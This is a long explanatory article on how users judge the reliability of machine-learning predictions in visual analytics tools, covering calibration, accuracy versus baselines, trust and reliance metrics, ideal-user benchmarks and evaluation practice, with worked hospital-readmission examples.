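# Perceived Reliability of Machine-Learning Predictions in Visual Analytics: Why Users Over-Trust Models and Overlook Statistical Performance

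## What a chart of predictions shows about a model's reliability

Visual analytics combines interactive charts with automated models to analyse data. A hospital planner, for instance, might view a chart in which each dot is a discharged patient, coloured by a model's forecast of whether that patient will return within a month. The planner can filter the dots by ward or age, or click on one to see the patient's record. Analysts use such tools in fields including security, biomedicine and the social sciences.

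The definition of visual analytics only gradually came to include models. Thomas and Cook's early definition, the science of "analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces", does not mention them. In *Visual Analytics*, Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) proposed a narrower definition that includes automated analysis alongside interactive charts, and this was largely how they distinguished the field from ordinary information visualization. By 2025, the automated part ranged from simple rules to machine learning and large language models, according to *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025).

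A user looking at a chart of a model's predictions has to decide how much to trust them. Perceived reliability is how dependable the user thinks the predictions are. Statistical performance measures how well the predictions match the truth on data outside the training set. The user may be a lay user with no training in the subject or machine learning, a domain expert who knows the subject (such as a nurse), or an ML practitioner who builds models. For any of them, perceived reliability can differ from statistical performance, and the chart is often the only evidence they have.

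### How a prediction reaches the screen

A hypothetical 71-year-old patient goes home after nine days in hospital with heart failure. A model's prediction for her starts as a row of data that includes her age, length of stay, diagnoses and blood results. Some entries may be wrong or missing. Sacha, Senaratne and colleagues (2016) call this source uncertainty in *The Role of Uncertainty, Awareness, and Trust in Visual Analytics*, a theoretical paper that traces error through such tools. It is common in real hospital data. For *Predicting unplanned readmissions in neurological patients*, Al-Kharabsheh and Ahmad (2026) built models from the records of 2,795 patients in Jordan. The record system did not distinguish planned from unplanned readmissions, so they inferred that label from the dates and causes of admission. They also dropped 12 of 54 candidate variables, including height and weight,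 because more than a fifth of the values were missing. A chart of the resulting predictions may show none of this.

The model then turns the row into a number, say a 0.62 probability that she returns. Its builder chose the type of model, the settings and the variables, and Sacha and colleagues count each choice as another source of uncertainty. The analyst rarely sees those choices being made. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) found that machine learning typically ran as a fixed step before the analysis began.

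Next the software compares 0.62 with a cut-off, here 0.5, and stores the label "will return". This easily overlooked step discards a lot of information, because patients at 0.51 and 0.98 get the same label. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) notes that keeping only the predicted class is common practice in classification.

Finally, the tool draws a red dot. Dots hide one another where patients crowd together, and a large dataset has more points than the screen has pixels. Formatting can also suggest a precision the data never had. *Beyond Trust Building* (Han and Schulz, 2020) gives the example of a tool that averages five rough estimates and prints the result to ten decimal places. *Model Literacy* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who reads scatterplots competently may still be unable to reason from one when a model has produced the axes,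 for example as weighted mixtures of many variables, instead of taking them directly from recorded quantities such as age.

These errors accumulate because each stage inherits earlier errors and adds its own. Sacha and colleagues recommended measuring uncertainty at every stage, but they knew of no method for measuring it in the link between model and chart.

A user at the hospital screen who asks "Is this reliable?" could therefore be asking about the model, the prediction or the chart. The model's reliability is measured by averages over many patients. The reliability of the prediction for the 71-year-old depends on whether the model learned from enough patients like her and on how much those patients' outcomes vary. The chart is reliable if the red dot accurately conveys what the model computed. It is easy to chart a poor model faithfully or a good one misleadingly, so Han and Schulz want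 users to question the data, the computation, the visualization and the interaction separately. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) divides these concerns into five levels, from the raw data to the evaluation of results and the user's own expectations.

### What "92% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 return. The model flags 80 patients, and 50 of those return. The overall return rate of 10% in this invented example is close to the 11% that *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* (2025) reports for its patients within 30 days.

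| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 870 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here 50 plus 870 out of 1,000, or 92%. The baseline is the accuracy of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome. Predicting that no patient returns is correct for 900 patients, so the baseline is 90%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who do return, 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of returning patients whom the model flags, 50 out of 100, or 50%.

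Three in eight of the model's flags are false alarms, and the model fails to flag half of the patients who return. A planner who sees only "92% accurate" above the chart may well assume that a red dot is right about nine times in ten. Most of the 92% comes from the 870 patients who stayed well and whom the trivial rule would also have classified correctly. The model makes 80 errors, compared with 100 for the trivial rule.

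Comparing the model with the baseline can also understate the model's value. The baseline, which predicts that nobody will return, finds none of the patients the hospital is looking for, while the model finds 50. If the hospital wants to know which patients to call after discharge, the model is much more useful than a gain of two percentage points suggests.

Real readmission models show the same pattern. In Al-Kharabsheh and Ahmad's data, 8.9% of patients had an unplanned readmission, so a rule predicting none would be right 91.1% of the time. Several of their nine models had exactly that accuracy. Three of those had an AUC of 0.5, meaning they did no better than chance at telling returning patients from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returns than to one who does not, so a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model the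 researchers selected also had 91.1% accuracy, with an AUC of 0.671, and they advise against using it for individual patients.

When outcomes are rarer, a useful model can even be less accurate than the baseline. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (2026) used 10,031 cases, of which about 4% were readmissions. Its most accurate version scored 91%, about five points below the accuracy of predicting that no patient would be readmitted, and it found only 28% of the readmitted patients. Another version found 79% of them, but its precision was 0.13, or roughly seven false alarms for each correct flag.

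A much better model can also have a lower accuracy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its accuracy was 79%, but 49% of the tumours were malignant, so always guessing "benign" would have scored only about 51%. ADNEX also caught 414 of the 434 malignant tumours. Someone comparing only accuracy would still rank the hospital's 92% above ADNEX's 79%.

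ADNEX's accuracy is modest partly because its cut-off was deliberately low. The model flagged any woman whose estimated risk was 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed malignant tumours. Van Calster and colleagues argue that these mistakes almost never matter equally in medicine, and that performance statistics alone cannot determine whether to use a model.

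### What the model can tell about one case

All the figures so far describe the model over many patients. Information about a single patient has to come from elsewhere.

A confidence score is the probability a model attaches to one prediction. For the 71-year-old, the prediction is "will return" and the score is 0.62. For a patient whose probability of returning is 0.2, the prediction is "will not return" and the score is 0.8, so a designer has to make clear which of the two numbers the chart displays. People act on the score as if it measured reliability. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who sees a score of 90% on a malignant lesion and may scrutinise the follow-up less. Many models compute their scores with a formula that makes the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These scores obey the rules of probability, but,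 as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) stresses, the formula does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

Model calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the formal condition that, for every value p between 0 and 1, predictions with confidence p are correct with frequency p. If 50 patients each get a score of 0.8, then 40 of the predictions should be correct; if only 30 are, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Analysts check this by grouping predictions with similar scores and plotting each group's average confidence against its actual accuracy in a chart called a reliability diagram. They often summarize the gaps as the expected calibration error, which is their average weighted by group size. Suppose 200 predictions average 0.9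 and 160 are right, while another 800 average 0.7 and 560 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the weighted average is 2 points, and a user who sees only that average could miss the 10-point gap in the first group.

Current models are still commonly overconfident. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared stated probabilities with accuracy on medical question sets and found every model overconfident on every set. The probabilities stated by GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points. On one set, it gave 93.2% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, so the probabilities were little help in distinguishing its safer answers from its riskier ones.

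A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. In the test by Van Calster and colleagues, the ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make every woman's predicted risk too low to recommend advanced surgery. Calibration can also worsen after a model goes into use, when conditions no longer resemble those of training.

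A predictive distribution is the range of possible outcomes for one case, with the probabilities a model assigns to them. For a yes-or-no outcome it has only two probabilities, here 0.62 for returning and 0.38 for not returning. The distribution matters more when the outcome is a quantity. Two patients might both have a forecast of 12 days in hospital, one with an 80% chance of staying between 10 and 14 days and the other with an 80% chance of staying between 3 and 40. Their bars would be identical in a bar chart of the forecasts, but a bed manager would want to treat the two cases very differently.

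An edge case is a case close to a decision boundary or unlike most of the training data, where errors are more likely. A patient with a score of 0.51 is an edge case if the cut-off is 0.5, because a slightly different blood result could change the label. A 19-year-old is also an edge case if the model was trained on only three patients under 25, even if her score is 0.9, far from the cut-off. The confidence score can show that a case is near the boundary, but it may not show that the training data included few similar cases.

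That gap reflects both noise in the outcome and a lack of data. Patients with identical records fare differently because, for example, one falls at home and another has a relative who checks their medication. If 500 of 1,000 similar past patients were readmitted, a predicted probability of 0.5 is well supported, and a standard 95% interval around that rate runs from about 47% to 53%. If 2 of 4 were readmitted, the model may again output 0.5, but the interval runs from about 15% to 85%. More records would narrow the second interval but would do little to reduce the uncertainty about any one patient in the first group. In the Jordanian study, the highest-risk group had a readmission rate of 38.7% (12 of 31 patients), and the same kind of interval runs from roughly 24% to 56%.

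*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* points out that the usual test of calibration assumes every case has one true label. That assumption does not always hold. Records show whether a patient returned within a month, but whether the return was "unplanned" can be a matter of judgement. A model's confidence in such a case cannot justifiably exceed that of the people who supplied the labels.

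### Trust, reliance and the aim of matching them to performance

In this literature, trust is a user's attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues adopt Lee and See's widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is whether the user follows a prediction or overrides it. A nurse may say in a survey that she has little faith in the readmission model and still telephone every patient it flags, because she has no time to check the list herself. The two measures often agree, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites evidence that stated trust and trust shown in behaviour can diverge depending on the kind of interaction and the risk involved.

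Overtrust is more trust than a model's performance warrants, and undertrust is less. Over-reliance is the behavioural counterpart of overtrust. It means following wrong predictions, and experimenters can count how often this happens when they know the right answers. Trust calibration means bringing a user's trust into line with what the model can do. It differs from model calibration, since users may accept every prediction from a perfectly calibrated model or learn to discount an overconfident model's scores.

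Because these terms compare an attitude with a fact, a trust score alone cannot show overtrust. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make such scores easier to interpret. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition in policing and 227 about biometric payment, each after a short video, and proposed treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. This is a sensible warning sign, since few systems deserve complete trust, but even a moderate score could be far too high for a bad model. The respondents were also judging hypothetical uses, and the survey did not compare their answers with measured error rates.

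Visualization researchers long pursued the simpler goal of raising trust. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues gathered 200 papers from 12 years of work on "enhancing trust" in machine learning through visualization, and used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. They also surveyed 27 people online, most of them ML practitioners or researchers. Most respondents disagreed that a single performance figure is enough to judge a model. In answer to an open-ended question about what they would like to see visualized, four named the importance of the input variables and one named uncertainty. The group is too small to provide strong evidence, but the answers suggest that even trained people look first at how a model works.

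In an early position paper on trust in visual analytics, Sacha and colleagues treated the user's awareness of uncertainty as the deciding factor in trust. In their scheme, trust is highest when the results contain no uncertainty and the user knows it, and when the results do contain uncertainty but the user wrongly believes they contain none. The two situations feel alike to the user. They illustrate the danger with a crime analyst who may incriminate an innocent person after a tool suggests a hidden link between pieces of evidence. *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* (Boley and Sun, 2022) adds a case in which the user is wrong about the uncertainties but happens to have about the right amount of trust, until an unexpected kind of error occurs.

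Han and Schulz distinguished trust building from trust calibration. Trust building increases a user's trust in a system, for instance by making its computations visible or explaining its results. Trust calibration aligns that trust with what the system deserves, for instance by communicating uncertainty. When a system deserves little trust, the two aims conflict, because increasing the user's trust makes their judgement worse. Han and Schulz wanted users to keep "a healthy skepticism", a theme that a 2026 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, took up again.

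All of these papers argue from theory and from earlier studies of automation. None includes an experiment testing whether users of visual analytics overtrust models, or whether awareness of uncertainty corrects this. Han and Schulz themselves doubted that simply showing users the uncertainty would be enough, because most users find uncertainty hard to reason about and charts of it hard to read. They also left open how to measure trust calibration when a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness may both change during the analysis.

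## How studies decide that a user trusts a model too much

Han and Schulz left open how to measure trust calibration, and researchers still use several methods. They ask users how much they trust a model, count how often users follow its predictions, or calculate what an ideal user would have done with the same display. These methods can disagree about whether a user trusts a model too much or too little.

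### Asking users how much they trust the model

In *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?*, Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues (2022) identified rating scales as the most prominent measure of trust in visualization research. Some studies ask a single question, such as how much the participant trusts the visualized predictions, from 1 to 9. Others average the participant's ratings of several statements, after reversing the scores of negatively worded ones.

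The trust scale by Jian and colleagues has 12 statements, six positive and six negative, and 179 papers had used it by 2019. Gutzwiller and colleagues tested it and found that people reported significantly more trust when the positive statements came first than when the negative ones did or when the order was random. Two studies could therefore report different trust scores because they ordered the statements differently.

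Trust ratings can also differ from choices. Elhamdadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose a map to guide a fire engine in a hypothetical emergency and also rated the maps for trustworthiness. People did not always choose the maps with high ratings. Studies seldom tell participants what "trust" means, so it is hard to know whether the ratings or the choices failed to measure it.

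To look for overtrust, researchers have to relate users' trust ratings to the model's performance. They can randomly assign users a good or a bad model and check whether the ratings differ. This tests whether trust responds to performance, but doesn't establish what the right rating would have been.

### Counting what users do with predictions

Behaviour is easier to compare with the truth. Suppose a nurse reads the records of 100 past patients, half of whom returned to hospital within a month, and has to say which ones did. For each patient she gives her own answer, sees the model's prediction and confidence score, and then answers again. On her own she is right about 70 patients, and the model is right about 80. The invented results break down like this:

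| Model's confidence | Both right | Only model right | Only nurse right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Low | 18 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 100 |

The nurse and the model disagree about 38 patients. She switches to the model's answer for 25 of them, 16 times correctly and 9 times wrongly, and finishes with 77 right answers. The usual measures describe her as follows:

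| Measure | Formula | Nurse's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the model ÷ all cases | 87/100 = 87% |
| Switch rate | switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 25/38 = 66% |
| Share of wrong predictions followed | wrong predictions that match the final answer ÷ all wrong predictions | 15/20 = 75% |
| Over-reliance after disagreement | switches to a wrong prediction ÷ disagreements where the model was wrong | 9/14 = 64% |
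| Correct reliance after disagreement | switches to a right prediction ÷ disagreements where the model was right | 16/24 = 67% |

The agreement rate overstates the model's influence because the nurse had already given the same answer as the model for 62 patients before she saw its predictions. To avoid this problem, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the switch rate alongside agreement and judges whether reliance was appropriate only in cases of initial disagreement. The share of wrong predictions followed also overstates the model's influence, because it includes six patients about whom the nurse would have been wrong anyway. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, likewise criticizes the common practice of counting how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, because a person's decision may match the advice without being influenced by it.

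The switch rate doesn't measure whether the switches were right, so researchers split it into one rate for good advice and one for bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) did this with 400 online workers, who each answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The workers answered alone, received advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The paper's appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people adopted helpful advice divided by the rate at which they adopted unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed bad advice as often as good advice. The nurse's ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.04, so she barely distinguished the model's good predictions from its bad ones.

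Either rate alone can be misleading. A nurse who ignored every prediction would have an over-reliance rate of zero but only 70 right answers. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, three more cautious ways of presenting the advice tended to reduce over-reliance, but mostly because people followed the advice less overall, even when it was good.

When the answer is a quantity, such as length of stay, researchers often use the weight of advice:

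(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a bed manager first guesses that a patient will stay 8 days, sees a forecast of 12 and changes her answer to 11, the weight she gave the forecast is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's. The formula doesn't include the patient's actual length of stay. If he stays 9 days, the forecast made her answer worse, but if he stays 12, she should have moved further towards it.

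The formula can also give extreme values when the first estimate is already close to the advice. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study changed an estimate from 600 beans to 4,480 after the model suggested 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded weights above 5 or below −5. They also had to decide how much movement counts as reliance. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials with a threshold of 0.01, but in only 32.7% with a threshold of 0.99. A finding that users relied on the model in most cases could therefore depend entirely on the threshold.

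All measures that start from a disagreement need the user's own first answer, and asking for it may change what the user does next. Bo and colleagues argue that showing advice together with the question artificially increases over-reliance in experiments, because paid participants have little reason to think for themselves. Even if they are right, many visual analytics tools show the prediction before the user has formed an opinion, so an experiment that asks for a first answer could underestimate over-reliance in such tools.

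### Why high agreement can be reasonable

When a model is more accurate than the user and the user can't tell which of its predictions are wrong, the user does best by accepting all of them. The nurse agreed with the model 87% of the time and got 77 right. She would have got 80 right by agreeing every time, even though many readers would say she already trusted the model too much because she accepted three-quarters of its mistakes.

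A nurse can follow wrong predictions without trusting the model too much, because she learns which ones were wrong only afterwards. If a prediction has a 90% chance of being right and her own judgement has a 70% chance, she should follow the prediction, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. An experimenter who counts the wrong predictions she followed would record those cases as over-reliance.

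Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a resulting contradiction. In many experiments, people with a model's help do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. But when researchers break down the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong predictions, which suggests that people followed the model too much. The nurse's results fit both patterns, since she scored below the model but lost more answers by following bad predictions (nine) than by ignoring good ones (eight).

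Bo and colleagues found a similar result with logic questions. Participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. The advice was right half the time, so always following it would have scored slightly higher. But the researchers had deliberately mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts, so the 50% did not reflect how accurate GPT-4o really was. Someone who had found chatbots to be right much more often than that could reasonably have followed the advice and still received a high over-reliance score.

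### Comparing users with an ideal user

Deciding whether a user relied on a model too much requires an account of what the right amount would have been. A group at Northwestern University that includes Yifan Wu, Ziyang Guo, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman derives one from decision theory. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, imagine an ideal user who takes part in the same experiment, sees the same display, reads it perfectly and always chooses the action with the best expected score. They calculate three numbers:

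- the baseline, R₀, which is the ideal user's expected score without looking at the display, knowing only how common each outcome is;
- the benchmark, R₁, which is the ideal user's expected score after looking at it;
- the value of the information in the display, Δ = R₁ − R₀.

The real participants' average score, B, then falls on this scale at (B − R₀) ÷ Δ. A result of 0 means they did no better than an ideal user who never looked at the display, and 1 means they got everything the display had to offer. If B is below R₀, they may still have learned something useful from the display, but their scores give no evidence of it.

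Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a decision about salting a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation may be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, which makes the chance of freezing 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. The user loses 100 points for failing to salt before a freeze and 10 for salting unnecessarily, so salting is the better choice once the chance of freezing exceeds about 9%. An ideal user who knows only the average chance, 8%, never salts and loses an average of 7.96 points per decision. An ideal user who also sees the standard deviation salts when it is 4 or 5 degrees and loses an average of 5.69. Showing the uncertainty therefore reduces the average loss by 2.27 points. A chart of the forecast temperature alone doesn't reduce it, however carefully it is read, because the forecast is the same every day.

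The nurse would get 70 cases right by always using her own judgement and 80 by always following the model, so the baseline is 80, the better of these two fixed policies. The model is right in 54 of the 60 high-confidence cases but only 26 of the 40 low-confidence ones, while her own accuracy is 70% in both groups. Her best strategy is to follow the model when its confidence is high and her own judgement when it is low, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 right answers. Showing confidence scores can therefore add at most two correct answers in 100, so an experiment on these cases that found no benefit from the scores would be very weak evidence that people neglect them.

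Even an ideal user makes mistakes that the usual formulas classify as over-reliance. By following every high-confidence prediction, this user accepts 4 of the 14 wrong predictions that contradicted a correct first answer, a rate of 29%. Researchers who treat zero as the target expect more than users can achieve with the information on the screen.

Some studies use a stricter standard. Bo and colleagues calculated a "best possible" score of 62.1% on the logic questions by taking whichever of the two answers was right each time, and they attribute the gap between that and the actual 46.1% to inappropriate reliance. The equivalent score for the nurse would be 94, since she and the model were both wrong about only six patients. She could reach 94 only with hindsight, so the 12 points between 82 and 94 reflect the limits of her evidence and shouldn't be counted as a failure of trust.

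#### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues extended the method to reliance on a model. They define a user's reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from the user's own. A user over-relies when this level is higher than the ideal user's. In the example, the ideal user follows the model in 20 of the 38 disagreements, or 53%, and the nurse follows it in 25, or 66%, so she does over-rely by this definition.

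Guo and colleagues then calculate how many right answers the nurse loses by relying on the model too often. An ideal user who had to follow the model in exactly 25 disagreements, as she did, would follow it in all 20 high-confidence disagreements and in 5 of the 18 low-confidence ones. That user would expect about 81.4 right answers, so the nurse's excess reliance loses her about 0.6 of an answer. She loses another 4.4, the difference between 81.4 and her actual 77, by following the model in the wrong cases. They call these two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a fraction of Δ.

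The distinction affects what a designer should do. A warning that the model is often wrong might bring the nurse's switch rate down to 53%, but her score would hardly change if she still couldn't tell the good predictions from the bad, so she needs help telling them apart.

#### What the benchmark changed in earlier studies

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments and found something in each that the original analysis had missed. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better than the participants that always following it beat nearly every group, and even an ideal user would gain very little from also considering the human answers. The experiment could measure how far people followed a good model, but it was a poor test of whether people and a model can do better together.

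Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave participants law school admission questions and a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the model's answers did not improve participants' results, and the researchers suspected that they had caused over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the model more often than the ideal user would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss but were slightly worse at discriminating between cases. This supports the worry that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour under study.

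These results weaken the usual account of overtrust, although the size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. An ideal user's score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation on past data can overfit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind their main figures gives an upper bound. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and their conclusions held.

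Wu and colleagues had already found that a missing baseline could make a display look better than it was. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants used charts of predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus. With one of the charts, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible payoff. But an ideal user who always left at the same time, without looking at any chart, would have earned between 90.1% and 96.4% of that payoff, depending on the scenario. Participants also had little financial reason to look at the charts, because doing so could add less than 10% to what they could earn by ignoring them.

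Comparing users with an ideal user can also show that they did better than their probability estimates suggest. Kale and colleagues (2021) showed people the predicted scores of a fantasy sports team with and without a new player. Participants decided whether to pay for the player and estimated the probability that the team would score higher with him. Their estimates were poor, but their decisions were close to the ideal user's. Wu and colleagues found that the estimates varied informatively with the charts but were on the wrong scale. A participant who reports a badly wrong probability may still have taken in the uncertainty, so a study that measures only probability estimates can make people look more careless than they are.

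More recently, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applied the same idea to the information that people leave unused. In a deepfake-detection task, it estimated that the model's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible value of information, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. Decisions people made with the model's help contained only about 30%, so they were discarding, or failing to recognise, much of the information in the model's predictions. Simple overtrust would be an odd description of this result, even though some participants surely accepted wrong predictions.

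#### Limits of the ideal user

An ideal user knows things that real users often don't, such as the model's accuracy and their own. If nobody told the nurse that the model was right 80% of the time, her 77 may have been a sensible response to what she knew. In the bus experiment, a more extreme case, each set of arrival times had a different average, so an ideal user could work out the entire distribution from the average alone. Under the benchmark, a chart that showed no uncertainty was therefore as informative as one that showed the full distribution, though it would not be for a real passenger.

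*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists this reliance on an ideal decision-maker among its limitations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also defines a prediction's value by its best possible use, and notes that people may misinterpret the prediction or give it too much or too little weight. The benchmark is an upper limit on how much a display could help someone, and experiments are still needed to measure how close people get to it.

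Guo and colleagues' version is also limited to choices between two answers, so it does not fit the bed manager who settles on 11 days after considering 8 and 12. It cannot distinguish a nurse who misjudges the model from one who misjudges herself. The results also depend on the scoring rule. The nurse's example gives a missed readmission the same weight as a false alarm, but Van Calster and colleagues stressed that these two kinds of error seldom matter equally in medical models.

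Researchers have not settled on a common approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, found three different views of reliance and clear gaps in how researchers measure it. "Over-reliance" in a paper's abstract may therefore refer to any of the quantities above.

### How researchers test visual analytics tools

Most of the experiments so far used simple displays and online workers. Research on full visual analytics tools has usually relied on weaker tests, if it has tested the tools with users at all. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024) collected 542 visualization techniques intended to increase trust in machine learning, published up to September 2023. Users had not evaluated 196 of them (36%), down from 51% in the team's earlier survey of 200 techniques. Some of the 196 may have had thorough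 numerical tests on benchmark data instead.

The other 64% includes techniques evaluated through interviews with experts before, during or after a tool's development. These interviews can show that experts like a tool, but not whether they trust it too much. Only 27 techniques, or 5%, had a comparative evaluation. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues explain that a new tool often has no direct counterpart, but it could usually be compared with a plain table of the same predictions. Without some alternative to compare, researchers can't tell whether the visualization changed anyone's judgement.

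Coverage of topics is also uneven: 338 techniques addressed performance, 84 addressed awareness of uncertainty, and only 24 addressed user bias, a topic the survey describes as absent from almost all visual analytics systems. The field set out to increase trust and has seldom checked whether users trust models too much.

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, looked more closely at 52 papers on interactive tools that help people understand or improve models. Every paper supported its tool with case studies, typically one to three examples of someone using it to make a discovery. About 65% also reported users' opinions. Only eight papers (15%) measured how well users performed, and only 19 described any effect of users' actions on the model or the process of building it.

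Experts who had helped design a tool often also evaluated it. Design studies had 2 to 20 participants, and in three papers the authors served as experts. Many of the tools were demonstrated on familiar datasets, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST, where researchers already knew which patterns to expect. Subramonyam and Hullman compare such a case study to an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help at least once but not whether it helps on average.

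In most of the papers, the evidence that a tool worked was an expert's statement that a chart had revealed something about the model. If the expert was reading too much into the chart, the study would have counted that as a success, which is a worse problem for judging overtrust than a small sample. Such misreadings are a real risk because about 31% of the tools used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can produce clusters where none exist.

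Subramonyam and Hullman chose papers about improving models and left out those focused on how people use and trust the results, so their percentages do not describe research on trust as a whole. They accept case studies as reasonable for exploratory work but object when papers draw general conclusions from them. They ask researchers to report where users were confused, how long it took to find the examples, and how the model performed before and after a user's changes.

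Better experiments will not help much if they measure the wrong outcome. Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation* that trust and confidence are confusing outcomes for displays of uncertainty. Their review, which first appeared in 2024, gives the example of a study from 2000 that advised against certain displays because they made viewers less confident in the values they read. If the values were uncertain, lower confidence may have been the correct result. In a later survey, some people who make charts said they left out uncertainty because it might reduce trust in their conclusions. A researcher who scores displays by how much trust they produce will also favour leaving uncertainty out.

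Mason and colleagues also criticise tests that ask participants to read off a probability or a variance, because these questions make uncertainty the message of the chart. They think uncertainty should act as noise that makes weak patterns harder to see, an effect they call signal suppression. They also object to the ideal-user benchmark because it implies that people should be less averse to risk, while other researchers expect a good display of uncertainty to make people more cautious. This objection seems weaker, because a scoring rule can include a heavy penalty for bad outcomes, as the one for salting does, and the ideal user will then act cautiously.

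Signal suppression suits some tasks better than others. A chart that makes unreliable trends hard to see would help someone looking for a trend across hospital wards. But a nurse deciding whether to phone a patient needs to see the probability itself, because her decision depends on whether the risk is 10% or 60%.

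## Interviews and observation: what people look at when they judge a model

To learn which evidence people use when they judge a model, researchers watch them work with it or question them about it, usually in small groups. Trust ratings and switch rates don't provide this information. Most participants in the studies below had some training in machine learning, yet they often judged models by signs that had little to do with statistical performance.

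### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether charts that explain a model help model builders find problems. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common difficulties, then built those difficulties into a new task. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven employees, who had been in their current roles for two months to six years, each explored the data and answered ten questions while the researchers recorded them.

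Six participants used a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so software can draw each one as a curve. The other five used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each variable pushed a trained model's prediction up or down. Both tools ranked the variables by importance, plotted the effect of a single variable, such as age, and broke down the prediction for one person. Both models were about 90% accurate on test data.

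| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model of 1994 incomes would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant variables | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
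| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too little to debug with | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, but even that overstates how well they did. The questions about outdated data and debugging came close to prompting doubt, and they accounted for 18 of the 29 detections. For the four faults in the data themselves, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections. Kaur and colleagues also marked generously, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

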